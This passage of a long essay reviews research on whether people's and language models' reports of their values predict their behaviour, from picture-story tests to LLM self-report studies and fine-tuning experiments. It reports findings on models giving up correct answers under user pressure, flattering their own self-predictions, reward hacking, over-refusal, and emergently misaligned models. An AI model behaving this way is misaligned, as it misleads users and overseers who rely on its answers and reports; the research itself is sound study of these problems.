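McClelland expected the stories to predict what people do over the years when left to themselves, such as how they get on in their careers. He expected questionnaires to predict how they respond when somebody sets them a well-defined task. In 1992 William Spangler published a meta-analysis of 105 studies of achievement, with these average correlations:

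| | Careers, income and the like | School grades, test scores and the like |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Questionnaires | 0.13 | 0.15 |

All four figures are low, and those for the stories are slightly higher in both columns, so McClelland was only partly right. Experiments that Joachim Brunstein and Günter Maier published in 2005 showed a clearer division. Students' implicit motives predicted how hard they worked at a mental task, while their self-attributed motives predicted whether they chose to continue it.

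Spangler's figures also allow a rough check of the belief-only claim. If a motive affected behaviour only through a belief about it, the correlation between stories and behaviour should equal the correlation between stories and belief multiplied by the correlation between belief and behaviour. Spangler found a correlation of 0.088 between stories and questionnaires. Because questionnaires measure beliefs imperfectly, the result has to be divided by their reliability, which averaged about 0.75 in the studies that Köllner and Schultheiss collected:

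```
If the whole effect goes through the belief:   0.088 × 0.13 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.015
What Spangler found:                           0.22
```

Even if only a fifth of the variation in people's answers reflected what they believe, the expected correlation would be just 0.06, so noisy reports of beliefs can't easily explain the gap. This calculation assumes linear relationships and combines averages from different sets of studies.

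Intelligence might explain the link between story scores and income, since people who score highly on the stories also tend to do well on intelligence tests, and intelligence predicts income. Few of the studies separated the effects of intelligence from those of the motives. Intelligence is less likely to explain another finding, from researchers who paged people at random moments of the day. Those whose stories showed more interest in close relationships were more often talking to somebody when the pager went off. These results are good evidence that self-reports leave out something that predicts conduct. They are weaker evidence about what causes conduct, because none of the researchers changed anyone's motives or beliefs.

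### Are picture stories reliable?

One objection is that counting themes in made-up stories is a poor way to measure anything. In 1972 the sociologist Doris Entwisle pointed out that people who write about success in response to one picture often don't in response to the next. She argued that a test whose items agree so little with one another is unlikely to predict anything else.

In *The reliability of a Picture Story Exercise measure of implicit motives* (Schultheiss, Liening and Schad, 2008), 90 students wrote stories about the same eight pictures twice, two weeks apart. Coders agreed well on how to score the stories. Scores from different pictures agreed as poorly as Entwisle had said, with values from −0.02 to 0.43, when psychologists usually hope for at least 0.7. But students' total scores were moderately stable over the two weeks, with correlations of 0.37 for achievement, 0.39 for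 power and 0.61 for close relationships. An earlier meta-analysis had found average correlations of 0.60 after a week and 0.37 after a year.

Schultheiss and colleagues explain this by comparing the students with children at a summer camp. One child regularly became aggressive when other children approached him but not when a teacher told him off, and another did the reverse. Each child's behavior varied between situations but was consistent within each one. Similarly, one student may have learned to see a chance to achieve something in a picture of a laboratory, and another in a picture of a trapeze. If so, each student should respond similarly to the same picture both times, and to some extent they did (the average correlations were between 0.21 and 0.40).

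This reply seems reasonable, and it fits the evidence better than an older theory that people satisfy a motive by writing about it and so drop it from the next story. But if the laboratory and the trapeze appeal to different people, the total score may measure how many situations interest someone, and the achievement motive looks less like a single trait. The same doubt arose about whether Ruth and her brother have one kind of generosity or two.

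Other researchers have looked for better statistics. Gruber and Kreuzpointner, in *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, got higher reliability by comparing scoring categories instead of pictures. *A dynamic Thurstonian item response theory of motive expression* describes a model meant to explain how stories can predict behaviour despite agreeing so little with each other. When critics attacked picture-story tests in 2000, Woike and McAdams, in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, accused them of reviewing the research selectively. But Herzberg, Scheffer and colleagues (2024), in *Using Dynamic Item Response Theory and Machine Learning*, still call it a "striking paradox" that a related picture test predicts behaviour but has weak reliability.

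Unreliable stories could make implicit and self-attributed motives look more independent than they are. Köllner and Schultheiss corrected for disagreement between coders, but not for people writing different stories on different days. Correcting with the two-week figure of 0.37 instead would raise their estimate for achievement from 0.14 to about 0.21, which is still low. The comparison between 0.015 and 0.22 still holds, because noise in the stories lowers both numbers in the same proportion.

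### Mistakes about one's own reasons

McClelland and his colleagues assumed from the beginning that people often can't tell what moves them. *Measuring implicit motives* cites a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in support. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers looked at four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

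Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgements by working out what would plausibly have caused them. In a related experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants read a woman's job application file. The file might mention, for example, that she was attractive or that she had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants' accounts of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had never seen the file. Those accounts were wrong for most of their judgements. Participants correctly identified what had affected their view of her intelligence, but so did the outsiders.

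These experiments changed the order of the stockings or the contents of a file, not a value or a belief about one. A preference for things on the right isn't a value. A shopper could be correct that she values quality but mistaken about why she picked a particular pair. So the results don't show a value influencing a choice without the person's knowledge.

These studies do weaken one defence of the belief-only claim, which is that Ruth knows she is fair through inner awareness of her motives and not from watching what she does. If people's accounts of their reasons are often no better than an outsider's guess, that awareness is unreliable, though it may work better for lasting concerns than for a choice of stockings.

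### Expressing a value without knowing it

Many philosophers think that people are responsible agents only when they act on reasonably accurate reflection about themselves. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* (2018), the philosopher John Doris concludes from psychology that people are too ignorant of themselves for that. He proposes that they exercise agency when their behaviour expresses their values. As Alfano explains the view in *The Nietzschean precedent for anti-reflective, dialogical agency*, these values must be strong and longstanding, and the person must be willing to treat them as justifying what they do. But the person needn't know that they are willing to do this, or realise that their behaviour expresses a value at all.

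If Doris is right that people express values without having beliefs about them, then values don't act only through such beliefs. On his account, a nurse who sits down with frightened patients expresses her kindness even if she has never thought of herself as kind. But Doris is describing what would count as agency, and evidence that people make mistakes about themselves doesn't show that their values influence their actions when they're mistaken.

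Doris uses the word "defeater" for a cause of someone's behaviour that they wouldn't accept as a reason for it, like the position of the stockings. In *"Defeaters" don't matter*, Ward and Machery (2018) argue that people can exercise agency even when defeaters are present. Suppose a woman votes for a candidate whose policies she has supported for years, but would have stayed undecided if his name hadn't come first on the ballot. Her vote can express her values even though the ballot order, which she wouldn't accept as a reason, also influenced it. Ward and Machery say that to support his own theory, Doris must show that some actions express a person's values without any reflection. In *Collaborating agents*, Doris (2018) defends both the sceptical challenge and his theory, with amendments.

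Even examples like that wouldn't quite refute the belief-only claim, since the nurse might be acting on a tacit belief that she is kind, without reflecting on it. The evidence on implicit motives is more useful because those researchers at least asked people what they thought of themselves.

### Learning about oneself from one's own behaviour

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which he developed in the 1960s and 1970s, concerns how people's actions influence their beliefs about their attitudes, rather than the reverse. Bem proposed that when people have only weak or unclear inner evidence about their attitudes, they infer them from what they do, much as an observer would.

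Bem applied this to an experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith. Students spent an hour on dull tasks, and the experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were fun. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger thought that lying for so little made them uncomfortable, and that they changed their opinion to relieve the discomfort. Bem thought they noticed themselves praising the tasks for almost no money and concluded that they must have liked them. When he described the experiment to outsiders, they guessed the same pattern of ratings.

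Later work suggests that both were partly right. In 1977 Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper asked students to write essays defending political positions. Students who defended a position far from their own changed their opinions much less if they could blame their discomfort on the booth they were sitting in. For students who defended a position close to their own, being able to blame the booth made no difference, as Bem's theory predicts.

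A 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser is more relevant to action. They asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" in their front gardens. Only 17 per cent of those with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 per cent of people who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks before. Even signing a petition about keeping California beautiful raised the figure to nearly half. Freedman and Fraser suggested that someone who agrees to a small request may become, in their own eyes, "the kind of person who does this sort of thing".

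This is a large effect, and a change in self-image would explain why it spread from litter to road safety. But Freedman and Fraser changed people's behavior without measuring their beliefs about themselves. Agreeing to the first request might instead have made people care more about good causes, or made it more awkward to refuse the next stranger. If self-perception was responsible, a belief about oneself led to an action, but values might also be able to act without such a belief.

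### Telling people what they are like

A more direct way to give people a belief about themselves is to tell them what they are like. Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen tried this in a Chicago school in 1975. For eight days, adults told one class of fifth-graders, about ten years old, that they were tidy. They told a second class that it *ought* to be tidy, and left a third alone. When the researchers handed out wrapped sweets, the first class put most of its wrappers in the bin, while the other two put in fewer than half of theirs. The difference remained two weeks later.

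In a second study, the researchers told second-graders either that they were good at arithmetic or that they worked hard at it. Both groups improved more than children who were only urged to do well, though praising and rewarding correct work also worked. The researchers thought that urging a child to be tidy fails partly because it implies that the child is untidy.

The tidiness study fits the belief-only picture well, since the adults tried to change what the children believed about themselves. But each condition had only one class, so a stricter teacher or a tidier group of friends could explain some of the result. The researchers also counted wrappers but didn't measure what the children believed. Eight days of praise might have taught the children to enjoy a clean classroom, in which case the adults also changed a value.

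A 1980 study by Joan Grusec and Erica Redler gives some reason to think that people's beliefs about their values matter. After children had shared something, an adult told some of them that they were helpful people and told others that sharing was a nice thing to do. Eight-year-olds who were told they were helpful were later more generous than those told that sharing was nice. Five-year-olds showed no such difference, perhaps because they don't yet think of people as having lasting traits. If the praise worked only by making sharing more pleasant, it is less clear why the wording would matter at one age and not the other.

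The best-known experiments with adults concern voting. Just before an election, Christopher Bryan and colleagues (2011) surveyed people about how important it was to them either "to be a voter" or "to vote". In New Jersey, where 214 people took part, 90 per cent of those asked about being a voter went on to vote, against 79 per cent of those asked about voting. A smaller experiment in California found a gap of 14 points. These would be large effects for a change of a few words.

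The effect may not be real. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger experiment during primary elections and found almost no difference between the two surveys. A short, ordinary reminder to vote worked better than either. Bryan and colleagues replied that low-profile primaries were the wrong setting, because being a voter matters to people mostly when the election matters to them. Gerber's group tried again during elections for governor and still found no effect. Bryan and others argued in 2019 that different choices in the analysis would have revealed one. The effect depends too much on the analysis to be good evidence for either side.

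Even if the effect is real, it may not involve people's beliefs about their own values. Bryan and colleagues think the wording works because people want to be the sort of person who votes, and see a chance to become one. On that explanation, the survey appeals to something people already value and doesn't need to change what they believe they value.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Choice blindness experiments are better at changing a belief about oneself. In the original version, by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), people looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. They often explained their choice by citing features, such as earrings, that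 only the rejected face had.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended this to moral opinions in 2012. They stopped 160 people and asked them to rate their agreement with a page of statements, for instance about whether governments should monitor email. A patch of paper then came off the questionnaire onto the back of the clipboard, reversing two of the statements but leaving the ratings unchanged. When participants read their answers aloud and discussed them, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements. About half argued clearly for the opposite of their original position.

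Some participants may just have been polite or embarrassed. But later experiments found effects that outlasted the conversation. When people saw the same pair of faces again, they became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their political opinions and found that their opinions moved towards the false answers. Some of the change remained a week later, and it was larger when people had explained the answer that wasn't theirs.

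Here the experimenters really did move a belief about oneself, since participants came to think they held an opinion they had never reported. The later choices suggest that such a belief can affect what people do. But by then the opinions themselves had changed as well, and the act of arguing for them seems to have helped. Charles Taylor's view that people's descriptions of their values can reshape those values fits this very well. The results are therefore compatible with two routes:

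```
false belief about one's opinion  →  later choice
false belief about one's opinion  →  changed opinion  →  later choice
```

If the second route is the main one, what people care about still affects their choices without a further belief about it. The results also may not extend to firmer views. Many people have only a vague view about email monitoring, and it would presumably be harder to persuade Ruth that she had just defended cheating her clients.

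### Becoming honest by believing it

Alfano thinks something similar can happen to a person's character. Someone may become honest because she first falsely believed she was. Usually she calls herself honest and other people agree, or they call her honest and she agrees, and she then has an image to live up to. Alfano supports this mainly by argument, but the tidy schoolchildren are a plausible example.

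At first, this person's behaviour fits the idleness claim, since she believes she is honest but doesn't yet value honesty, and the belief makes her tell the truth. After some years she may come to dislike misleading people, and notice a wrong figure before she thinks about her reputation. Her belief that she is honest would then be true and would have helped make her honest, but she might no longer need it to tell the truth.

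To find out, someone would have to convince her that she wasn't honest after all and see whether she kept telling the truth. An adult could do the same with the schoolchildren by telling them months later that they were messy. If they still put their wrappers in the bin, the original label would have given them something besides a belief. Miller and his colleagues checked after two weeks whether the effect had lasted, but they never contradicted the label.

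## How well do AI systems' reports of their values predict what they do?

People's reports of their motives only weakly predict what they do. Researchers have recently asked whether the same is true of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Models are in some ways easier to study than people, because researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, each time in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. But it is less clear what it means for a model to have a value.

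### What is a value in a language model?

Suppose Ruth's firm uses a language model to check its invoices. Someone who says the model values honesty might mean that it has a stable tendency to choose honest options, such as pointing out an overcharge that nobody has noticed. Or they might mean that some internal state, a pattern in the numbers the model computes as it produces text, leads it to choose those options. The state would explain the tendency, as a pill's chemistry explains why it makes people sleepy. Two models could have the same tendency because of different states.

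*Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its decisions in detailed situations.

A few researchers have looked for preferences in models' internal activity. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes simple statistical predictors, called probes, trained on the internal activity of two models to predict which of two tasks each would choose. The researchers found a pattern that followed the models' preferences even when different prompts changed them. This matters because, as *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* points out, a probe might only have learned to recognise maths problems, which the model happens to choose often. If a new prompt makes the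 model avoid maths, such a probe will still predict that it chooses maths, but a probe that has found something like a preference should predict the change.

The main studies of self-reports compare a model's reports about itself with its behavior, without looking inside the model. If its values are internal states, these studies don't measure them directly.

Researchers collect models' self-reports by asking simple questions. One prompt in *Value Leakage* (2026) asks a model to rate from 0 to 100 how much it would "personally enjoy this activity", and tells it to give its honest preference and not a random number. Other researchers ask models how far they agree with statements about themselves, or which of two things they prefer. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, asks about every pair in both orders for its public rankings of models' values, because a model may tend to pick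 whichever option comes first. The answers are at best noisy signs of what a model believes about itself, if it has such beliefs.

### Comparing answers with choices

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI models and 47 American adults a standard questionnaire about the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten broad values, which include security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. Both groups also answered questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, about subjects such as money, marriage and work. Each question offered four courses of action, each expressing a different value.

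If the questionnaire predicted choices well, the values that scored highest on it would also motivate the most choices. The correlation between a value's score and the number of choices it motivated was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. With only ten values to compare, both figures are imprecise, so they are not good evidence that people are more consistent than models. The models seem to have understood the values. When the researchers told four models to pick the action that best expressed a particular value, the models chose correctly 89 per cent of the time.

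A bigger difficulty is that all ten models made nearly the same choices. The correlation between any two models' choices was at least 0.99, while pairs of people often differed widely. So the study can't show whether a model that claims to care unusually strongly about tradition also picks traditional options unusually often. The models' choices also matched the average person's almost perfectly, perhaps because some options were better advice. For example, someone who asks how to pay off a credit card needs a cautious plan, whether or not the adviser values security highly.

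Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, asked 24 models to rate their own altruism on a 15-item scale. The models then made 17 choices between a selfish and an unselfish option, three times each, such as whether to keep $100 or donate all of it, and whether to relax on a free Saturday or help a neighbour move. The self-ratings averaged 77.5 per cent of the way up the scale, but the models chose the unselfish option only 65.6 per cent of the time. Eighteen of the 24 rated themselves at least five percentage points higher than their rate of unselfish choices. One version of Grok rated itself at 89 per cent but chose the unselfish option 56 per cent of the time, while a small Llama model rated itself at 45 per cent and chose the unselfish option 62 per cent of the time.

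Andric calls this a "virtue signaling gap", but the two percentages measure different things. Someone who rates themselves 6 out of 7 for altruism isn't predicting that they will give away all their money in five cases out of six. The models were also advising a friend rather than deciding for themselves, and a considerate adviser might well tell a friend to keep some of the $100.

Even if models overstate their altruism, their reports could still show which models are more altruistic, provided they all overstate it by a similar amount. The correlation between claimed and actual altruism was 0.36. With only 24 models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.66, so this study doesn't settle whether the reports are informative in this way.

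Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gives a clearer answer. Most earlier studies used questionnaires designed for people, which may ask about traits that models don't have. Contreras wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and put each item to each of 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each model's answers were very consistent across runs.

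The models also replied to 20 everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same five traits. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and these ratings was 0.09. Contreras also had three AI models rate the replies, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the human ones (0.51), so the models differed in ways observers could see. People and AI judges agreed most about guardedness, yet its correlation with self-report was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than most models, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

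The correlation was higher for verbosity, at 0.40. This might be because verbosity is easy to observe, or because models have less reason to present themselves as brief than as careful. But the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a correlation of zero, and the models' reports of their verbosity hardly predicted how many words they wrote (0.12).

### Is the report about this model?

A correlation between a model's reports of its values and its behaviour doesn't show that the model knows anything about itself in particular. It could predict its own behaviour from what it has read about AI assistants, just as someone could guess that a stranger would be annoyed if a colleague took credit for her work, because most people would be.

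Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine evaluations of twelve model versions from six companies. The topics included discrimination, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. One evaluation measured sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer when a user disputes it. The researchers recorded how often each model gave in on different exam subjects, then asked it to predict those rates. They also asked it the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlation between predictions and behaviour across the nine evaluations.

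| What the model has to go on | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

More information improved predictions, but asking a model about itself didn't. Each model's predictions correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. When models saw a record of their own past behaviour, the correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.28 when a different model read the same record. Outsiders also did about as well as participants in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment.

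Asking models about themselves made their answers more flattering. On the evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the sycophancy evaluation, one Llama model predicted that it would never give in on any subject. On a test of ability, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves.

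If all models behave alike in some situation, a model that describes AI assistants in general also describes itself correctly, and there is very little to know about that model in particular. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation in each model's behaviour was specific to that model. The share was about 4 per cent for the ability test and as much as 97 per cent for evaluations of whether models follow a policy during longer tasks.

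The two policy evaluations give the best chance of finding real self-knowledge. In both, models predicted their own behaviour better from the exact questions than from the general question (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). But the average of other models' predictions about *themselves* predicted a model's behaviour about as well (0.24 and 0.21). Long tasks are also hard to forecast from their opening, so even a model with good self-knowledge might do badly here. Across all nine evaluations, the models' predictions from the exact questions added a little to what researchers could work out from other models' behaviour, so the reports may contain some self-knowledge, but not much.

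Larger models did not do clearly better. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and on the evaluations where they could compare these with smaller models, the accuracy of direct self-reports differed by only 0.02. The estimate is uncertain enough that larger models could still be modestly more accurate.

These findings create a problem for applying the belief-only claim to language models. The claim needs a model's values to produce its beliefs about them, but the reports suggest a different origin:

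```
What the claim needs:       this model's values         →  its belief about them  →  what it does
What the reports suggest:   text about AI assistants    →  its report about itself
```

A model might have more accurate beliefs about itself than its reports suggest. But if its beliefs are as generic as its reports, its own values did little to produce them, and values can't act through beliefs they didn't help produce.

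### When stated values do predict behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar cite five studies as finding that models' stated preferences or values predict what they do in particular settings. The best evidence among them comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five models which they preferred in each pair of 72 entities that people might donate to. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of the two a user should donate to. The two sets of answers gave almost identical rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also more often refused to give advice about entities they ranked low.

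Slama and colleagues then told the models that correct answers in a reading test would win money for one of the entities. Two models did slightly better when the money would go to an entity they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. For the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required web searches or computer security skills, preferences made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to detect a slight effect.

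The model with the strongest effect also refused to answer reading questions more often when a less preferred entity would benefit. In some of these refusals it said that answering would be cheating, but this would have been just as true for an entity it preferred, so its stated reason did not reveal the preference.

The reports predicted behaviour very well when the behaviour was much like the report. "Which of these do you prefer?" and "Which of these should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. Answering questions about a passage of text is a different sort of task, and training strongly pushes models to answer correctly whoever benefits. But preferences may affect effort in ways that accuracy doesn't show. In *Value Leakage*, how long models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it.

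Three of the other studies predict behaviour mostly from models' choices, not from what models say about themselves. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models 3,000 dilemmas and used their choices to rank 16 values for each model. In one dilemma, a model must decide whether to conceal another AI system's dishonesty so that promising medical trials can continue. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy or truthfulness higher also did better on HarmBench, a test of whether models go along with harmful requests (correlations of 0.51 and 0.43). Models that ranked care for others higher did worse (−0.48), perhaps because care can be a reason for breaking rules.

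Chiu and colleagues also asked two of the models directly which values mattered more to them. The resulting rankings correlated slightly negatively with the rankings from the models' choices (−0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked and first when choosing. This part of the study is evidence against relying on self-reports to predict behaviour, although the study as a whole is often useful for predicting behaviour from values.

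In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, Tim Hua and colleagues (2026) used earlier data in which models answered questions that set two values against each other, such as legal justice and sharing experience. They ranked each model's values by how strongly its answers expressed them. For four models, these rankings predicted better than chance which of two values the model would favour in longer conversations. But rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values generally didn't make the model less likely to refuse.

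*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that models' choices between pairs of outcomes fit a coherent ranking, and that these choices become more coherent as models grow larger. Such choices are close to self-reports, because the model only says which outcome it prefers and doesn't bring either about. Coherent preferences don't necessarily affect a model's other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices correctly predicted 94 per cent of further choices of the same kind, but the preferences did not reliably work as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that preferences estimated from dedicated tests didn't carry over to strategic games.

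The last of the five studies, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), offers more support for self-reports. It compares models' choices between experiences, their ratings of how they are doing and the tone of their replies. These measures agree more closely in larger models. Models also tend to act on bad experiences by ending the conversation when they can. On this evidence, self-reports may be more informative about a model's reaction to the current conversation than about how it would behave in other situations.

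Blandfort and Pawar point out that none of these studies tested whether a general description of AI assistants would have predicted the behaviour equally well. In Slama and colleagues' experiment, for example, another model's ranking of the 72 entities might have predicted the donation advice almost as accurately. If so, the rankings would still be useful for predicting the advice, but they would not show that a model has any special knowledge of its own preferences.

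### Are the questionnaires to blame?

Perhaps models know more about themselves than these questionnaires show. Even in people, scores on broad personality questions rarely have a correlation above 0.20 with any particular behaviour. Questions about a specific action predict behaviour better. For example, someone's answer to "Do you intend to go running this week?" is a better predictor of whether they will go than their answer to "Are you an energetic person?"

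In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how well broad and specific questions predicted the behaviour of eleven models. The specific questions came from the theory of planned behaviour, which psychologists use to predict actions from people's attitudes and intentions. In four tasks, the models played a risky card game, faced pressure to agree with a wrong majority, said how confident they were in their answers, and sorted words in a way that could reveal stereotypes. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour, leaving out the stereotype task. That is close to the figure for people. Answers to the broad questions predicted almost nothing about the models' behaviour.

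However, a model can read everything earlier in a conversation, including its own answers. It may behave consistently only because those answers are in front of it. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questions and the tasks in separate conversations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Agreeing with a wrong majority | 0.47 | −0.07 |
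| Risky card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The relationship disappeared for agreeing with the majority. The models gave fairly similar answers about themselves in both conditions, but their behaviour in one condition did not predict their behaviour in the other. Asking a model to assess a policy seems to have nudged it towards following that policy, which would mean that the questionnaire helped to produce the behaviour it appeared to predict.

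The averages also hide large differences between models. Only two of the eleven, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations, both at around 0.65. For the other nine, the correlation was negative or indistinguishable from zero. Some models' self-reports therefore appear to be informative, but anyone relying on a model's reports would first have to check them against its behaviour.

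Models' answers also depend on the form of the question. Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the two methods' rankings of the models were unrelated. Huang and colleagues found that rewording the questionnaire changed the answers more than rewording the advice questions did. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found in 24 models that the match between stated and revealed preferences depends on how researchers ask. They argue that forcing a model to pick one of two options mixes its real preferences with effects of the format, since a model with no preference still has to choose.

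Poor questions therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Contreras asked about things models really do, but still in terms of broad tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact questions they would face, which is probably about as specific as a question can be, and the correlation rose only to 0.24.

A model may also lack a settled tendency that it could report. If small changes in a conversation reverse how a model responds to a majority, then "I tend to go along with the majority" is neither clearly true nor clearly false of it. A failed prediction about such behaviour is as much evidence of the model's inconsistency as of poor self-knowledge. Byrnes similarly doubted that there is always a fact about what a person values.

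### What could a report screen off?

If a model's report about a value screened off the value from its behaviour, anyone who had the report would learn nothing more about the behaviour by examining the value. A weak report can do this only for a value that hardly matters. If the relationships are linear, screening off requires

```
r(value, behaviour) = r(value, report) × r(report, behaviour)
```

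where r is a correlation. No correlation is larger than 1, so the value can't have a stronger correlation with behaviour than the report does. Contreras found an average of 0.09 between reports and behaviour. A value that a report like that screened off would explain less than 1 per cent of the differences in how people rated the models.

The alternative, which Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest, is that the reports miss most of what shapes the behaviour. One of their evaluations measured reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour at 0.89, while the model's own predictions from the exact questions reached only 0.29. So the self-reports can't have screened off whatever made the models behave alike. That may have been the wording of the questions or similarities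 in training rather than a value, but a report that leaves out so much can't stand in for the causes of a model's behaviour.

This doesn't refute the belief-only claim, because a model's reports may not match its beliefs. A model could correctly believe that it often gives in to users, act on that belief, and still tell researchers that it never gives in. The flattering answers make this a reasonable worry. Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways to encourage franker answers, and none worked generally, but they can't fully rule out that some models' beliefs are more accurate than their reports.

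A report that closely tracks behaviour raises a different problem, because both may have the same cause. Suppose a model's training text speaks warmly of a certain medical charity. The model may then rank the charity highly when someone asks about its preferences, and also recommend it to a user who wants to donate, without any belief about its own preferences playing a part:

```
Through a belief:   preference  →  belief about the preference  →  report and advice
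Common cause:       training text  →  report
                    training text  →  advice
```

Slama and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 and above, which either structure could produce. They think learned associations are the likelier explanation, but they say their experiment doesn't establish what causes what. They asked about preferences and donations in separate conversations, so the models can't have been repeating an answer they could see.

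The stereotype task in Kocielnik and colleagues' study shows especially clearly that a good predictor may not be a cause. The more firmly a model said that it intended to sort the words without bias, the more its sorting followed stereotypes, even when the question and the task were in separate conversations. Stated intention was therefore among the best predictors in the study, but it predicted the opposite of what the model said it would do. The researchers attribute both the stated intention and the stereotyped sorting to the model's training.

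## What happens when an AI system's values or its beliefs about them are changed directly?

Comparing a model's reports with its behaviour can't show whether its values produce either of them. Researchers can learn more by changing a model and watching what else changes, and they can change models far more thoroughly than anyone could change Ruth. They can give a model a new preference, train it on documents about how AI systems behave, or alter its internal activity while it answers a question. These changes test different arrows:

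| What researchers change | What they then measure | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| A preference or habit | What the model reports about itself | value → report |
| The descriptions of AI systems that a model learns from | What the model does | self-description → behaviour |
| Internal activity | Reports and behaviour | internal state → report, internal state → behaviour |

### From a new habit to a self-report

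In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned some models on risky choices and others on cautious ones, which means they trained finished models further on a smaller set of examples. None of the examples contained a statement such as "GPT-4o is risk-seeking". But when the researchers later asked the models about themselves, the models described their new tendencies fairly accurately. These conversations didn't mention the earlier choices, so the models couldn't have inferred their tendencies by looking back at their own conduct, as Ruth might.

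Models' reports about themselves can also follow a later change in the other direction. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning and were then trained further to correct this. The models' descriptions of how harmful they were changed in step with independent measures of their harmfulness. But according to *Introspection Adapters* (2026), models without special training in describing themselves do so unreliably.

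Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report something more exact. They set up 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character chose the option with the higher weighted total. With two attributes and made-up numbers, the calculation looks like this:

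```
weights:    ceiling height 100, floor area −40   (attributes scaled from 0 to 1)
condo A:    100 × 0.8 − 40 × 0.5 = 60            Macbeth chooses this one
condo B:    100 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.1 = 46
```

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. They then used the models' new choices to estimate which weights they were using, and asked the models in separate conversations to state those weights.

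| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled weights and the weights behind the model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights behind its choices and the weights it reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reports from the model before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The same, after training in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

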